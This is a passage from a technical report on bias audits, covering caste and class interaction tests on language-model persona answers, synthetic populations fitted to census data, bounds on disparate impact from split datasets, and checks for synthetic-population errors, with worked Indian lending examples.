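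The researchers replaced this criterion with an additive baseline. They fitted one regression to all 10,000 personas:

predicted answer = constant + gender + age + orientation + class + religion + caste

Each term in the additive prediction is the average effect of one value, such as being Muslim. The interaction measure is the distance between a subgroup's actual average answers and the average of its additive predictions. In the balanced loan example, the overall approval rate is 60 percent. Being SC lowers it by 5 points and being poor lowers it by 10, so the additive prediction for poor SC applicants is 45 percent. Their actual approval rate is 40 percent, so the interaction lowers it by another 5 points.

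Some distance will always arise by chance, so the researchers needed to know how much to expect:

1. They split each persona's answers into the regression's prediction and the remainder.
2. They reversed the sign of the remainder for a random half or so of the personas and added it back to the prediction. This keeps the effect of every single identity but cancels any interaction.
3. They repeated this 2,000 times, recalculated the distance for all 738 subgroups each time, and put the distances on a common scale to allow for differences in group size.
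4. They recorded the largest distance in each of the 2,000 datasets, and flagged a real subgroup only if its distance exceeded 95 percent of these maximums.

The last step is meant to keep the chance of any false flag among the 738 subgroups at about 5 percent. Audits that use the older criterion often test it by shuffling the identity labels between personas. Shuffling removes all effects of identity, so an ordinary bias against women or Muslims is enough to make a subgroup look unusual.

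### Tests on data with known answers

To compare the methods, the researchers built 150 datasets from the real answers of three models. They kept the effects of single identities and removed all interactions, so any interaction a method flagged was a false positive. In other datasets, they added interactions of known size.

| | Usual criterion | Additive test |
|---|---|---|
| False flags per dataset | 66.1 | 0.09 |
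| Datasets with at least one false flag | 100% | 8.7% |
| Planted interactions found | 48% | 84% |
| Subgroups flagged in real answers, average of the 13 open models | 7.1% | 3.0% |

Replacing the shuffling with the sign reversal cured the usual criterion's false flags, but it then found only 32 percent of the planted interactions.

The 84 percent figure favours the additive test, because the researchers planted a pattern that the test had already found in real answers. They acknowledge that the comparison was unfair. The test's advantage over the best existing alternative is also much smaller than the table suggests. A separate regression for each scale, with error estimates that allow for unequal noise, gave false flags in 9.3 percent of datasets and found 76 percent of the same interactions. When an interaction affected only one questionnaire item, the item-by-item version of that regression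 found 97 percent of cases, compared with 53 percent for the additive test, though about half of the regression's flags were false.

Rounding can also make an interaction appear in the answers when the underlying effects only add. Suppose a model's underlying rating is 2.2 and two identities each add 0.2. Either identity alone gives 2.4, which rounds to 2, but both together give 2.6, which rounds to 3. With rounded answers, the additive test raised false flags in 20 percent of datasets, or 40 percent if flags caused by rounding also count as false. The models' real answers are whole numbers, so rounding may have caused some of the flags in those answers too.

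The 66.1 false flags are false only as evidence of an interaction, and the subgroups flagged may still be worse off. If a lender's model subtracts 10 points for being SC and another 10 for being a woman, SC women lose 20 points, and an audit should report that. The additive test would not flag them, because it measures only what remains after adding the separate effects. An audit of harm therefore still needs the plain approval rate for each subgroup.

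### What the models' answers showed

On the scale scores, the additive test flagged an average of 22 of the 738 subgroups per open model, and the usual criterion flagged 52. Only about nine were on both lists. When the researchers used all the items separately, the additive test flagged 55.

The combination of gender identity and sexual orientation produced the most flags on the scale scores in every model. Queer and heterosexual transgender personas both showed an interaction in all 13 open models. The effects were small in practice. A typical model scored a queer transgender persona 0.28 points lower on anxiety, on a scale from 0 to 21, than the separate effects of the two labels would predict.

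No subgroup involving caste showed an interaction in more than four of the 13 open models. The sample had too few personas in each combination of caste and class. Dividing 10,000 personas among 31 castes and six classes leaves about 54 per combination, compared with more than 800 for each combination of gender identity and orientation.

### Four versions of the same person

The researchers therefore tested caste and class with counterfactual personas. They took a persona and wrote four versions of it: a rich Brahmin, a poor working-class Brahmin, a rich Dalit and a poor working-class Dalit. Everything else stayed the same, including the scene. The interaction is then

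(poor Dalit − rich Dalit) − (poor Brahmin − rich Brahmin)

The subtraction removes the noise from the scene and the other attributes, so the researchers need far fewer personas. For comparison, they did the same with two changes they expected to interact very little, from adult to senior citizen and from middle to upper middle class.

The median size of the interaction between caste and class was 2.10, compared with 0.47 for the mild changes, and the caste and class interaction was clearly larger in 12 of the 13 open models. It was nearly as large as the 2.36 for queer transgender personas. The main test had flagged poor working-class Dalits in only two models, and only when it used the separate items. An auditor who ran only the main test would have concluded that the effects of caste and class are mostly additive.

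The models rated poor working-class Dalits as more conscientious, less outgoing and less neurotic than expected from the separate labels. For anxiety and depression, some models gave higher ratings than expected and others gave lower ones. These ratings don't show that a model would refuse such a person a loan, and a higher rating for conscientiousness could help the applicant. An auditor of a lending chatbot should use the same four versions but ask the chatbot whether it would approve the loan.

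### How far the findings reach

The researchers state that their results do not show how bias is distributed across India's population, and that an unflagged subgroup may still suffer harm.

Single flags are not very reliable. When the researchers drew 5,000 new personas and reran five models, only about half of the flagged subgroups appeared again, although nearly all the main transgender results did. The results also depended on wording. Under the original wording, 10 of the 13 open models gave queer transgender personas less anxiety than the separate labels predicted. Twelve models also answered two reworded versions, and this pattern appeared in only five models under one version and one model under the other. When the researchers used the separate items, the choice of scene affected the answers more than any identity did in all 13 open models.

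The balanced design also creates some contradictory people, such as a man described as lesbian. A flag for such a subgroup may be caused by the contradiction. The main transgender results do not involve these cases. The study covers only pairs of attributes, so it cannot isolate bias that arises only for, say, poor Dalit women.

The researchers call their caste list a simplified working version. It mixes broad ranks such as Brahmin, individual communities such as Yadav, and official categories such as OBC. It also treats Dalit and SC as separate values, although they largely describe the same people. An auditor interested in official categories could use only SC, ST, OBC and General. With six classes, the same 10,000 personas would then include about 417 for each combination of caste and class, so the main test could measure each combination much more precisely.

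## How closely fairness scores from synthetic data track real ones

Researchers can test an audit on synthetic people directly by running the same audit on real data. They take a real dataset that has both a model's inputs and a protected attribute, build synthetic people from part of it, and compare the fairness scores. No published experiment of this kind appears to use Indian data. Results on other data range from near-perfect agreement to a synthetic audit that missed a 19-point gap, depending largely on which links between attributes the generator could learn.

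### Splitting real datasets and rejoining them

In their July 2025 paper, Ramineni and colleagues used three datasets common in fairness research. Adult covers 45,222 people from a US census file, and the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. COMPAS covers 5,278 US defendants whom a commercial program scored for risk of reoffending. German Credit covers 1,000 borrowers.

The researchers set aside 30 percent of each dataset as the real test set and divided the columns of the rest between two files. One file had the protected attributes and a few other personal details. The other had the remaining attributes, and only one attribute appeared in both. This imitates a lender's file and a census table that have only occupation in common. The researchers trained a decision tree on the file without protected attributes, joined the two files to create synthetic people, and compared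 the tree's fairness scores on those people with its scores on the real test set.

Two of the joining methods assume conditional independence given the shared attribute, and they give nearly the same results. Another sorts people into hidden classes and treats all attributes as independent within each class.

The synthetic files closely resembled the real data on a score that compares the table for each pair of attributes, where 1 is a perfect match. The score averaged 0.978 for Adult, 0.953 for COMPAS and 0.926 for German Credit. But a file that treated all attributes as unrelated still scored 0.895, 0.913 and 0.920. The average is insensitive because many pairs, including 43 of the 78 in Adult, come from the same file, and joining the files copies them. A high average is therefore weak evidence that the synthetic data reproduces the few links an audit depends on.

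The fairness scores are more informative. The table shows how far DI on synthetic data was from DI on real data. The ranges cover the three joining methods and two choices of shared attribute.

| | Two files joined | All attributes unrelated | CTGAN, trained on complete records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.002 to 0.162 | 0.669 | 0.048 |
| Adult, race | 0.063 to 0.144 | 0.390 | 0.003 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.000 to 0.057 | 0.211 | 0.212 |
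| COMPAS, sex | 0.016 to 0.079 | 0.138 | 0.351 |
| German Credit, sex | 0.015 to 0.068 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| German Credit, age | 0.170 to 0.218 | 0.195 | 0.199 |

Treating sex as unrelated to everything else gives a disparate impact (DI) of about 1, so an error of 0.669 implies that the real DI for sex in the Adult dataset was about 0.33. The best joined file gave a DI within 0.002 of the real value.

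### Why these joins were easier than an Indian one

The most accurate result for sex in Adult used "relationship" as the shared attribute. The original dataset lists husbands and wives separately, which would nearly reveal a person's sex. Ramineni and colleagues merged them into "spouse", but the merged attribute still contains much of the same information, since about 61 percent of the men in the dataset are spouses, compared with 14 percent of the women (an odds ratio of about 9.5). Spouses are also much more likely to earn over $50,000, and the decision tree received the attribute as an input. The one column that the files shared therefore accounted for most of the gap between the sexes. A broad occupation group is unlikely to be as closely linked to caste as "relationship" is to sex.

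A different problem with the COMPAS test is that its shared attribute was the program's own risk score, which no census contains. The paper's text attributes the perfect result for race to the separate violent-crime score, but its detailed table lists that result under the general score.

German Credit comes closest to an Indian lending audit, because the files shared only housing or property. For age, the joined files did no better overall than assuming no links, although the paper's text says they beat the simpler methods. The test set also had only 300 people, about 57 of them aged 25 or under, so the approval rate for young borrowers would have a margin of error of about 12 points.

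Even in Adult, accuracy depended on the measure. When relationship was the shared attribute, the two conditional-independence methods reproduced DI very accurately, but their estimates of the equal opportunity difference for sex were useless. Those estimates were off by 0.070 and 0.071, compared with 0.071 for the file with no links.

### Listing every population that fits

A joined file gives a single fairness score, which depends on an assumption the auditor can't check. In August 2025, Ramineni and colleagues instead computed the score for every joint distribution in the feasible set.

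Their method handles three yes-or-no attributes. Suppose the lender from the first example approves everyone with savings. A public table shows that 120 of its 200 SC applicants and 280 of its 800 other applicants have casual work. The lender's files show that 100 of the 400 casual workers and 360 of the 600 salaried workers have savings. Let c be the number of SC casual workers with savings, and k the number of SC salaried workers with savings. The two tables then determine everything else:

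| | SC, savings | SC, none | Others, savings | Others, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual work | c | 120 − c | 100 − c | 180 + c |
| Salaried work | k | 80 − k | 360 − k | 160 + k |

There are eight unknown cells and six independent equations, so two numbers remain free. No cell can be negative, which limits c to between 0 and 100 and k to between 0 and 80. The fairness measure follows directly:

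DI = ((c + k) / 200) / ((460 − c − k) / 800)

The program tries 100 evenly spaced values for each free number, which makes 10,000 combinations, and keeps those that satisfy all the constraints. It then reports the lowest, highest and average DI, which in this example are 0, 2.57 and 1.02.

The two sources often also disagree about the shared attribute, for example because a larger share of the lender's applicants are salaried than in the census. The method then keeps the public table and takes from the lender only the share of people in each occupation who have savings.

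The number of combinations grows too fast for a realistic audit to try them all. With two private attributes, one shared attribute and two public ones, there are 18 free parameters. Trying 100 values for each would mean testing 10³⁶ combinations.

### Wide bounds and an average that can be far off

To test the method, Ramineni and colleagues drew 1,000 joint distributions at random and treated each as the truth, with a randomly generated classifier to audit. They paired each truth with 25 sets of marginals, one correct and 24 distorted, which gave 25,000 cases. They removed scenarios with a disparate impact (DI) above 5.

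The bounds contained the true value every time. With correct marginals this is guaranteed, apart from small gaps in the grid, because the truth is itself one of the distributions that fit. The bounds also held when the marginals were distorted, which is more impressive. But they were very wide, with an average distance between the lowest and highest values of 1.83 for DI and 0.57 for demographic disparity. An audit with disparity bounds that wide might show only that a lender approves SC applicants somewhere between 40 percentage points less often and 17 points more often than others.

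The average over the feasible set had almost no bias, with a mean error of −0.010 for DI and −0.002 for demographic disparity. Individual estimates were much less accurate. The standard deviation of the errors was 0.41 for DI and 0.15 for demographic disparity. If the errors roughly follow a bell curve, about one audit in three would miss the true DI by more than 0.41. A lender with a true DI of 0.75 could appear to have a DI of 0.35 or 1.15. Ramineni and colleagues describe the average as reasonably accurate in most cases, but an auditor who examines one lender does not benefit from errors cancelling out across 25,000 cases.

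The lack of bias is also largely due to the simulation's design. The researchers drew the true joint distributions from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random sets of shares. In its simplest form, it gives every joint distribution equal weight, so once the correct marginals are known, the truth is equally likely to be anywhere in the feasible set. The average over an even grid must therefore be right on average. For demographic disparity, a method that always reported no gap would also have had almost no bias, because random truths favour each group equally often.

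### Random truths and a society with caste

True distributions drawn at random are a poor model of Indian society. With equal weights, the protected group averages half the population and is as small as India's SC share in only about 2 percent of draws. Belonging to the group in these draws is also as likely to help as to hurt. In India, caste tends to disadvantage the same groups in work, schooling and savings, so the true distribution is likely to lie towards one end of the feasible set.

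In the savings example, suppose 15 of the 120 SC casual workers and 35 of the 80 SC salaried workers have savings. SC applicants then have savings less often than others in the same kind of work.

| | SC applicants with savings | DI |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | 0 of 200 | 0 |
| Truth in this example | 50 of 200 | 0.49 |
| Conditional independence | 78 of 200 | 0.82 |
| Average over the feasible set | 90 of 200 | 1.02 |
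| Upper bound | 180 of 200 | 2.57 |

Here the average would lead an auditor to report equal treatment when SC applicants are half as likely as others to get a loan. Averaging is even worse than assuming conditional independence. The marginals allow the share of SC salaried workers with savings to be anything from 0 to 100 percent, so the average over an even grid is 50 percent. The lender's files show that 60 percent of all salaried workers have savings, but the average for SC workers would still be 50 percent if that figure were 40 or 80. The same problem applies to many other minorities. An auditor should report the bounds and not use the average as an estimate.

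The bounds can still be conclusive. Ramineni and colleagues reduced the Adult dataset to capital gains, marital status and sex, with marital status as the shared attribute. Every feasible DI was below 0.8, so that classifier selected women less than four-fifths as often as men. This is the paper's strongest result because it doesn't depend on any assumption about the missing relationship between capital gains and sex.

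The paper also repeats the experiment with joined files. It reports DI errors of 0.190 and 0.178 for sex in German Credit, but the July paper lists the same two figures under age and much smaller ones for sex. One of the papers has probably mislabelled them.

### Calculating the bounds directly

An auditor who wants only the lowest and highest DI doesn't need to list every distribution. Kallus and colleagues had already derived formulas for the exact limits when decisions and race are in separate datasets. Within each group of the shared attribute, the approval rate and racial mix limit how many minority members the lender could have approved, by the same rule that limits the overlap of any two totals. Adding these limits across groups gives the overall bounds. In the savings example, the calculation gives 0 to 100 SC casual workers and 0 to 80 SC salaried workers, as the grid did.

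The formulas also make it easy to see what narrows the bounds. Suppose the shared attribute is neighbourhood instead of occupation, and the lender's 1,000 applicants live in two of them:

| | Applicants | SC applicants | Approved | SC applicants approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 190 | 180 | 76 | 66 to 76 |
| South | 810 | 20 | 486 | 0 to 20 |
| Both | 1,000 | 200 | 562 | 66 to 96 |

Only ten applicants from the north are not SC, so at least 66 of the 76 approved there must be SC. DI lies between 0.53 and 0.82. The auditor can't tell whether it is above 0.8, but can be sure that SC applicants are approved at a lower rate. The more segregated a city is, the more an auditor can learn from neighbourhood data. Caste counts for small areas are therefore especially valuable in an Indian audit, provided the lender records addresses precisely enough to use them.

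Kallus and colleagues applied their method to mortgage lending and to doses of the blood thinner warfarin, where additional assumptions narrowed the bounds. They also give confidence intervals for the bounds, because the two datasets are usually samples.

The bounds on disparate impact (DI) require the Scheduled Caste (SC) share within each group to be the same in the census population and among the lender's applicants, even if the two differ in their mix of occupations or neighbourhoods. This requirement could easily fail in India. If SC casual workers are less likely to apply for loans than other casual workers, census shares will overstate the number of SC applicants, and the true DI could lie outside the bounds.

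US regulators have relied on single estimates despite this uncertainty. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau guessed borrowers' race from surname and address to support a case against Ally Bank over car loans, and the case ended in a $98 million settlement. Later studies of mortgages found that using guessed race tended to exaggerate the real disparity. Kallus and colleagues call any single estimate from such data "fundamentally spurious".

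Researchers have since extended the bounds approach to ask whether a decision would have changed if the same person had belonged to another group, which even complete records can't show. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) derives such bounds and applies them to COMPAS scores by race, age and sex.

### Synthetic test data from complete records

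Other experiments start from records that already contain everything the audit needs. Using generated records as test data in this way goes back to *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* by van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023), which addressed a shortage of people in small groups rather than a missing attribute. They trained CTGAN on a model's real test set, generated many more records for each small group, and measured the model's accuracy on them.

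Synthetic data can improve on the real data, even though the generator has no other source of information, because CTGAN learns patterns from everyone in the test set and applies them to small groups. If a test set has only 20 SC women, CTGAN can use what it learned from the other borrowers about how income relates to repayment. This reduces random error if the pattern is the same for SC women, but introduces bias if it isn't.

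van Breugel and colleagues compared their estimates with accuracy on much larger sets of real people. For subgroups defined by two attributes, the average error was 11.9 with synthetic data and 20.3 with the small test set alone. They also trained several generators on the same data and used the differences between them to put an interval around each estimate. They warn that the method can fail when a group has only a handful of real records.

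Another of their tests resembles fitting a survey to a census. They trained a generator on American cancer patients to predict how accurate several models would be on British ones. They drew a few attributes from the British distribution and used the generator to fill in the rest. The predicted accuracy was off by an average of 2.3 percentage points, compared with 25.8 when they used the American test set. This is good evidence that new marginals can correct old records when the relationships between attributes are similar in both places. An Indian auditor who fits a state's survey to one district assumes that caste and income are related in similar ways in the district and the state.

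### A privacy-protecting generator that lost the gap

Starting from complete records doesn't help a fairness audit if the generator discards the relationship the audit measures. *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (Yuan and Wang, 2025) tested a plan in which an auditor receives real records, makes a synthetic copy and deletes the originals. To make the copy differentially private, the generator adds random noise to the tables it uses, which limits how much any one person's record can affect the copy.

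The generator also keeps only some of the tables. It measures how strongly each pair of attributes is related, then selects the strongest links that connect all the attributes without forming a loop. For 14 attributes, that leaves 13 of the 91 possible pairs. The synthetic data can reflect the other 78 relationships only indirectly, through the selected links.

Yuan and Wang generated 100 synthetic copies of each dataset and computed six fairness measures for men and women. The table shows the difference in the rate of positive predictions and the average error across all six. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows what the average error would have been if an auditor had reported zero for every measure.

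| Dataset and model | Gap, real data | Gap, synthetic data | Average error | Average error if always zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, random forest | 0.193 | 0.011 | 0.078 | 0.092 |
| Adult, logistic regression | 0.014 | 0.005 | 0.083 | 0.097 |
| Adult, nearest neighbours | 0.172 | 0.005 | 0.095 | 0.111 |
| COMPAS, random forest | 0.131 | 0.081 | 0.073 | 0.087 |
| Diabetes, random forest | 0.014 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.011 |

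Yuan and Wang's figures don't support their conclusion that synthetic data is a good approximation for fairness audits. They base this conclusion on every average error being below 0.1. But on Adult, the random forest selected men and women at rates 19 points apart, while the synthetic audit showed a gap of 1 point. Reporting zero for everything would have been nearly as accurate, and would also have met the 0.1 standard in four of the five tests.

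Researchers found that results improved when they forced the generator to keep the link between the protected attribute and the true outcome. An auditor with complete records can make that correction, but one who has caste in one file and income in another can't.

Generators can also be less accurate for some groups than for others. Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation*, trace this to several causes. A model with few links between attributes may be adequate for one group but too simple for another whose attributes interact in more complicated ways. Estimates for small groups are also less reliable, and noise added for privacy usually distorts their counts proportionally more. They suggest training a separate generator for each group as a baseline. That would let the relationship between schooling and income differ between SC and other borrowers,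 but the SC generator would have fewer records to learn from.

### Chest scans for small groups of patients

The most favourable recent result comes from medical imaging. Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, audited models that detect COVID-19 in chest scans. They trained an image generator to produce scans for a given sex, age and diagnosis, then compared three test sets: 71,037 real images as the reference, 16,761 real images to represent the small set a hospital might have, and 71,037 synthetic images.

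They scored the models by the correlation between predicted and true diagnoses, where 1 is perfect, and measured how far each test set's score was from the reference score. For subgroups with fewer than 1,500 images in the small real set, the average error was 0.081 with synthetic images and 0.183 with the real ones. For larger subgroups, it was 0.178 with synthetic images and 0.070 with the real ones. Scores from the synthetic images also put the seven subgroups that could be compared in the same order as the reference scores.

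The comparison gave the synthetic images a large advantage. The researchers trained the generator on 62,829 real images, then pooled those images with 24,969 others and split the pool into the reference set and the small set. About 72 percent of the pool was therefore training data for the generator. A hospital with only the small set, which came from 187 patients, could not have trained that generator. The study shows that synthetic images can stand in for a large test set when the generator has plenty of training data, but not that they can make up for a lack of patients.

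The generator also represented age poorly. A separate model recognised the intended age group in only 33 to 37 percent of the synthetic images, compared with the 20 percent expected from guessing among the five groups. It recognised the intended sex in about 85 percent.

### Why these results don't carry over to census-fitted populations

Synthetic data from a generator trained on complete records can look like a population fitted to marginals, but the link between caste and a model's inputs comes from a different source in each.

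| | Trained on complete records | Fitted to marginals |
|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Inputs and protected attribute for the same people | Separate tables, with a survey or an assumption to connect them |
| Source of the link | Measured in the records | The survey's odds ratios, or the assumption |
| Typical error | Loses weak links and small groups | Gives the wrong link while matching every total |
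| Effect of more data of the same kind | Usually reduces the error | Makes the totals more precise but leaves the link unknown |

SynthPop++ falls between the two, because Neekhra and colleagues copied some attributes together from survey records and added the rest separately.

Complete records don't guarantee a better result. In the July 2025 experiment, CTGAN was given every column of COMPAS, yet its DI for sex was off by 0.351, a larger error than that of a file with no links between columns. CTGAN was run with its default settings, and careful tuning might have helped. But an auditor who has complete records can at least discover such an error by comparing the synthetic file with the originals.

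Populations built from census tables can be checked the same way when a separate sample of real records exists. *Synthetic Census Data Generation via Multidimensional Multiset Sum* (2024) did this for the US states of Nevada and Alabama. In Nevada, 11.59 percent of households in the real sample were of mixed race, compared with 6.27 percent in the synthetic data. In Alabama, the shares were 3.36 and 2.52 percent. An audit using the synthetic Nevada data would have had only about half as many mixed-race households as it should. Synthetic Indian populations could underrepresent households of mixed caste or religion in the same way.

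India has few public datasets for repeating the fairness experiments. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the data that fairness researchers use, includes a table of population counts for Indian states, but it contains no individual records. The survey also lists records of students at three colleges in Assam, with their caste, sex, family background and exam results. Those records could support a small test of an education model, but not of a lending model.

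IHDS-II would be better suited to the small-loan model. Researchers could split it into two files, one with caste and occupation and one with occupation and income, rejoin them by occupation, and compare the resulting DI with the one in the original survey. The result would reflect 2011–12 conditions and any errors in the survey, but it would be the first direct measurement of how much of a caste gap remains when occupation is the only link between caste and income.

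## Checking subgroup structure and reporting what remains uncertain

Auditors use a synthetic population because they lack the complete records it stands in for, so they can't compare it with those records. They can still find many of its faults with public data. Four checks catch different errors, and it makes sense to start with the one that takes the least work.

### Counting people who cannot exist

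The auditor can first check the file without outside data by counting combinations that law or logic rules out, such as SC Muslims or a mother younger than her child. If there are any, the auditor should correct the seed and fit again instead of deleting the records.

The list should include only what is impossible. Marriage at 15 is illegal in India but still happens, and a file with no married 15-year-olds could not be used to test whether a welfare system reaches them as intended.

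The auditor should also check for groups that are missing from the synthetic file. If a group makes up one in 1,000 households in a district, a random sample of 900 households has a 41 percent chance of including none of them, and IPF can't add them afterward. It also helps to count how many different survey respondents the synthetic people in each audited subgroup are based on, because 5,000 synthetic SC Buddhist women might all be copies of three respondents.

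### Comparing tables left out of the fitting

If the fitting worked, the synthetic population matches every table used in it. To check relationships those tables don't cover, the auditor has to leave a table out of the fitting and compare the population with it afterwards. The most useful table to leave out combines the protected attribute with a variable close to the system's inputs. For the small-loan lender, that could be SC status by type of work, which the census publishes.

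Suppose the auditor fits the first loan example using only the totals for caste and for type of work, and the file gives casual work to 100 of the 200 SC applicants. The table of caste by type of work, which the auditor left out, shows 120. The model approves 80 percent of salaried and 20 percent of casual workers, so DI is 0.87 in the file and 0.75 in reality. An error of 10 percentage points in the share of SC applicants who do casual work has put the lender above the 0.8 threshold when it is actually below. The auditor should therefore run the system on both versions and compare the DIs as well as the cell counts.

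After this comparison, the auditor should add the table to the fitting because it is better evidence than the seed. The table can't then serve as a check again, so the auditor needs to hold back another one, such as SC status by literacy.

No census table can be used to check the link between caste and income, but in rural areas the income bands in the Socio Economic and Caste Census (SECC) are a rough substitute.

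### Comparing odds ratios within each subgroup

The second check can't find errors that appear only when three attributes are combined. In this milder version of the earlier smartphone example, the real and synthetic populations have identical two-way tables:

| Smartphone owners | Real | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| SC women | 16 of 80 (20%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| SC men | 48 of 80 (60%) | 40 of 80 (50%) |
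| Other women | 209 of 420 (50%) | 201 of 420 (48%) |
| Other men | 277 of 420 (66%) | 285 of 420 (68%) |

IPF produces the synthetic column from a seed of ones. Across all 1,000 adults, the odds ratio between being a woman and owning a smartphone is 0.44 in both columns. But among SC adults, it is 0.17 in reality and 0.43 in the synthetic file. If a lender approved only smartphone owners, the file would overstate the approval rate of SC women by half.

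To find this error, the auditor needs a large enough survey that records all three attributes and was not used as the seed. With 80 SC women and 80 SC men, the 95 percent interval for the real odds ratio would run from about 0.08 to 0.34, which excludes the file's 0.43. With 20 of each, it would run from 0.04 to 0.69, and the file would pass. The auditor should report the interval along with the result, because passing a check against a very small survey is only weak evidence that the file is accurate.

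### Good scores with a bad subgroup

Developers usually publish scores that summarise a whole file. SynthPop++'s scores, for example, cover one attribute at a time and leave out caste. Even scores that include caste can miss errors large enough to matter in an audit.

An error in a small group hardly lowers the Kolmogorov–Smirnov score. Suppose SC women in a district's villages make up 2 percent of the file, and all of their incomes are wrong while everyone else's are right. The overall distribution can shift by at most 2 percentage points, so the score can't fall below 0.98.

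The result of a chi-square test depends on the size of the file as well as the size of the error. Comparing all eight cells of the smartphone example with the real shares gives a statistic of 9.6 for 1,000 synthetic people. This is below 14.1, the threshold for rejection at the usual 5 percent level, so the file passes. With 10,000 people and the same percentages, the statistic is 96 and the file fails. With several million people, even harmless differences would make the file fail.

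**Contingency similarity** for one pair of attributes is 1 minus half the sum of the absolute differences between the real and synthetic shares. In the example with casual work, every cell is off by 20 people in 1,000, so the score is 0.96 even though DI has gone from 0.75 to 0.87. In the smartphone example, every pair scores a perfect 1. Averaging across pairs hides errors further. With 13 attributes there are 78 pairs, and if one scored 0.80 while the rest scored 1, the average would be 0.997.

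A score based only on the protected attribute and the outcome can also mislead. In their July 2025 paper, Ramineni and colleagues measured how far the table of race by income in each synthetic version of Adult diverged from the real one, where 0 is a perfect match. The file with no links between attributes scored 0.005 and CTGAN scored 0.132, yet CTGAN gave a far more accurate DI for race. This is probably because the divergence also counts errors in the totals, which the file with no links had nearly right.

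### An outside test in four Indian cities

The fourth check compares the population with a survey that was not used to build it. Neto-Bradley, Choudhary and Challenor (2021), in *A microsimulation of spatial inequality in energy access*, did this for Coimbatore and Tiruchirappalli in Tamil Nadu and for Kochi and Trivandrum in Kerala. They wanted to estimate how much firewood and bottled cooking gas (LPG) households use in each city ward. The census has ward tables but doesn't record how much fuel households use, and the surveys that do record it don't cover individual wards.

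They used IPF, with each state's urban IHDS-II households as the seed and the 2011 ward tables as the totals. The tables covered caste group, household size, housing materials, main cooking fuel and assets such as televisions. A model estimated from the 2011–12 consumption survey then sorted the synthetic households into six groups by main cooking fuel, and a second model predicted how much fuel each household used. The fullest version of the second model adjusted for differences between cities and between neighbouring wards.

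The researchers made three comparisons:

1. They compared the population with the ward tables used in the fitting, which tests only whether IPF worked.
2. They added up the synthetic households for each city and compared them with the SECC, including attributes that had not been in the fitting. They describe this comparison but give no error figures, so readers can't judge how well the population did.
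3. They compared predicted fuel use with a survey of 24 low-income wards, carried out between October 2018 and May 2019, with 60 to 70 randomly chosen households in each.

In most of the 24 wards, the survey's average fell inside the fullest model's 95 percent interval. The results appear in a chart, without an average error. For firewood, a basic model with no local adjustments did about as well as the fullest one, though estimates for some wards in Tiruchirappalli were far off. For LPG, the basic model's estimates were too low, and adjusting for the city removed most of the shortfall. Estimates were still too low in a few wards, including Coimbatore's ward 57. Neto-Bradley and colleagues suggest that a government scheme to connect poor households to LPG had raised use there by the time of the survey.

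This is encouraging, but the test was fairly lenient. The fullest model had the widest intervals, so survey averages could fall inside them more easily. A miss is also hard to interpret, because the fault could lie in the synthetic population, the fuel models or seven years of change. The intervals reflect variation between households but not all the uncertainty in building the population. The method also assumes that attributes are linked the same way in every ward, which the researchers call an oversimplification.

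For a bias audit, the main limitation is that the researchers compared ward averages. A ward's average LPG use could be right while the estimate was too high for SC households and too low for others. A single ward has too few SC households to test this, but the 24 wards together have about 1,500 households. If a fifth of those are SC, that would be about 300, enough for a rough comparison by caste if the survey recorded caste. They have published an anonymised version of the data.

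The ward tables of main cooking fuel probably helped because they added local data on something close to what the researchers wanted to predict. For a loan audit, the closest census equivalents are the tables on assets and bank access.

An outside survey can also miss the same people as the seed survey. If both leave out families who live on construction sites, their results will agree even though both are wrong.

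### Three ways to repair a population

The easiest repair is to add a two-way table. In the casual work example, fitting to the table of caste by type of work restores the correct DI of 0.75. Another two-way table wouldn't help in the smartphone example, where all the two-way tables were already right. Repairing that file requires a table that combines caste, sex and smartphone ownership.

If no such table exists, the auditor can look for a better linking attribute. Before building anything, the auditor can use the formulas of Kallus and colleagues to calculate the bounds on DI for each candidate. The attribute with the narrowest bounds is usually the best link.

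The third repair, a small real sample with both attributes, costs more but can narrow the range of possible DI values far more. In the savings example, the lender approved 460 of 1,000 applicants, and the tables were consistent with a DI anywhere from 0 to 2.57. Suppose the auditor interviews 100 SC people with the same mix of work as the lender's SC applicants, and 25 of them have savings. The 95 percent interval for the share with savings is about 16.5 to 33.5 percent, which puts DI between 0.31 and 0.68. The auditor doesn't need to interview anyone else, because the lender's total determines how many of the other applicants have savings.

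The 100 people have to resemble the lender's SC applicants. If the auditor recruited them at a bank branch, too many would have savings, and the lender would look fairer than it is.

Some subgroups will remain too small even then. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues, 2026) reviews partial pooling, which moves a small group's estimate towards a shared average, and moves it further when the group has less data. Suppose 20 percent of the 25 SC women surveyed in a district have documents, compared with 30 percent of SC women state-wide. If true district rates typically differ from the state's by about 5 points, the pooled estimate is roughly 28 percent. This is usually more accurate than using either the state figure or the 25 interviews alone. But if SC women in that district really are much less likely to have documents, pooling will hide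 most of the difference, so an auditor who uses it should publish the unpooled figure too.

### How many interviews settle the loan example

In the example with payslips and tax returns, sampling error in a survey of 200 people left DI between 0.13 and 0.83, so the auditor couldn't say whether the lender's DI was below 0.8. Suppose the auditor interviews 800 people and finds the same percentages, so that 16 of 160 SC respondents and 192 of 640 others have documents.

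The odds ratio is still 0.26, but with four times as many people in each cell, the margin on the logarithmic scale is half as wide:

−1.35 ± 1.96 × √(1/16 + 1/144 + 1/192 + 1/448) = −1.35 ± 0.54

This gives odds ratios from 0.15 to 0.45. After fitting to the known totals, between 15.4 and 36.0 of the 200 SC applicants have documents.

| | Lower limit | Estimate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC approval rate | 7.7% | 12.0% | 18.0% |
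| Approval rate of others | 35.6% | 34.5% | 33.0% |
| DI | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

The whole interval is now below 0.8. Even if interviewing clusters of neighbours made the 800 interviews only as informative as 400 independent ones, the interval for DI would be 0.18 to 0.65.

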